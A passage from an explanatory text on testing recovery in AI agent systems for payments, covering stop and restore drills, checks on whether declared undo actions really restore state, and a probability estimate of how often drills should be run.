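Testers should then repeat the stops without a restart and confirm that the system reaches a safe state. They should judge the results from the bank's records the next day, because the queued payments go out at 8:00. The faulty module would pass a test that ended when the process stopped.

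Testers can also run restore drills, which include a rollback. In one drill, they let the new module queue a payment, restore a checkpoint saved before the payment was queued, and check that the recovery routine cancels the payment. In another, they let the new version work for a day, then reinstall the old version and check that it can continue with the memory and unfinished payments the new one left behind. They should time both drills, since a cancellation is too late if the payment has already gone out.

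Testing only on copies misses some differences from the live system, such as a missing permission, but testing on the live system can cause real losses if recovery fails. The company could run most drills on the test service and then repeat a few with one-cent payments between its own accounts. These payments would also test the live login and the bank's actual cancellation rules.

### Testing what a module says it can undo

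Testers should also try every inverse that a module's contract lists. For the new payment module, they would cancel one transfer shortly before 8:00 and request a refund for another shortly after 8:00.

Waghmare and Sufi show how such tests can correct a declaration. In one of their database tests, deleting a newly created table left behind an empty internal table that the database had used to number rows. The leftover table may be harmless, but the deletion did not restore the earlier state exactly, so the declaration should call creating the table compensable, not restorable.

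When undoing an action depends on a saved copy, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires the software to confirm before the action that the copy was saved, or else treat the action as harder to undo. A drill can test this by making the save fail. If the agent still edits the file without asking, the declared protection isn't working.

Lonkar warns that once developers have used test results to change an update, the same cases no longer count as fresh evidence about it. This also applies to drills. If the payment module fails when the agent stops after the bank's reply, its developers might fix only that case. Testers should repeat the failed case to confirm the repair, then stop the agent at points the developers did not know about.

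### How often to run a drill

Suppose every change to an agent system has a 2% chance of breaking recovery. If nobody tests it, the chance that recovery still works after n changes is

0.98ⁿ

If each change independently has a 2% chance of breaking recovery, the chance that recovery still works after 50 changes is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. If the company runs a drill after every ten changes and repairs whatever it finds, recovery starts each group of ten in working order. The chance that it still works is then lowest just before the next drill, at 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

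An emergency can happen after any change, not just the last one. If an emergency is equally likely after each of the 50 changes, recovery works in about 62% of emergencies without drills and 90% with them. To keep the chance of recovery above 90% at all times, the company would need to run a drill after every five changes.

The calculation assumes that each change has the same chance of breaking recovery, regardless of earlier changes. A new payment module is more likely to break the refund routine than a new email template, so the module should have its own drill before going live. The changes may also depend on each other. If one team makes the same mistake in several modules, they may all break recovery.

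The calculation also assumes that a drill finds every fault and that the repair is complete. Real drills miss some faults. Suppose one fault in five is of a kind that the drill never exercises, such as a failure that appears only at the end of the month. Each change then has about a 1.6% chance of causing a fault the drill can find and a 0.4% chance of causing one it cannot. After 50 changes, just before the fifth drill, recovery works with probability

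0.984¹⁰ × 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

Running the same drill more often raises only the first factor. If the company runs it after every five changes, for example, the result is about 76%, and it keeps falling as faults that the drill doesn't cover accumulate. To stop the decline, the company has to add month-end processing to the drill.
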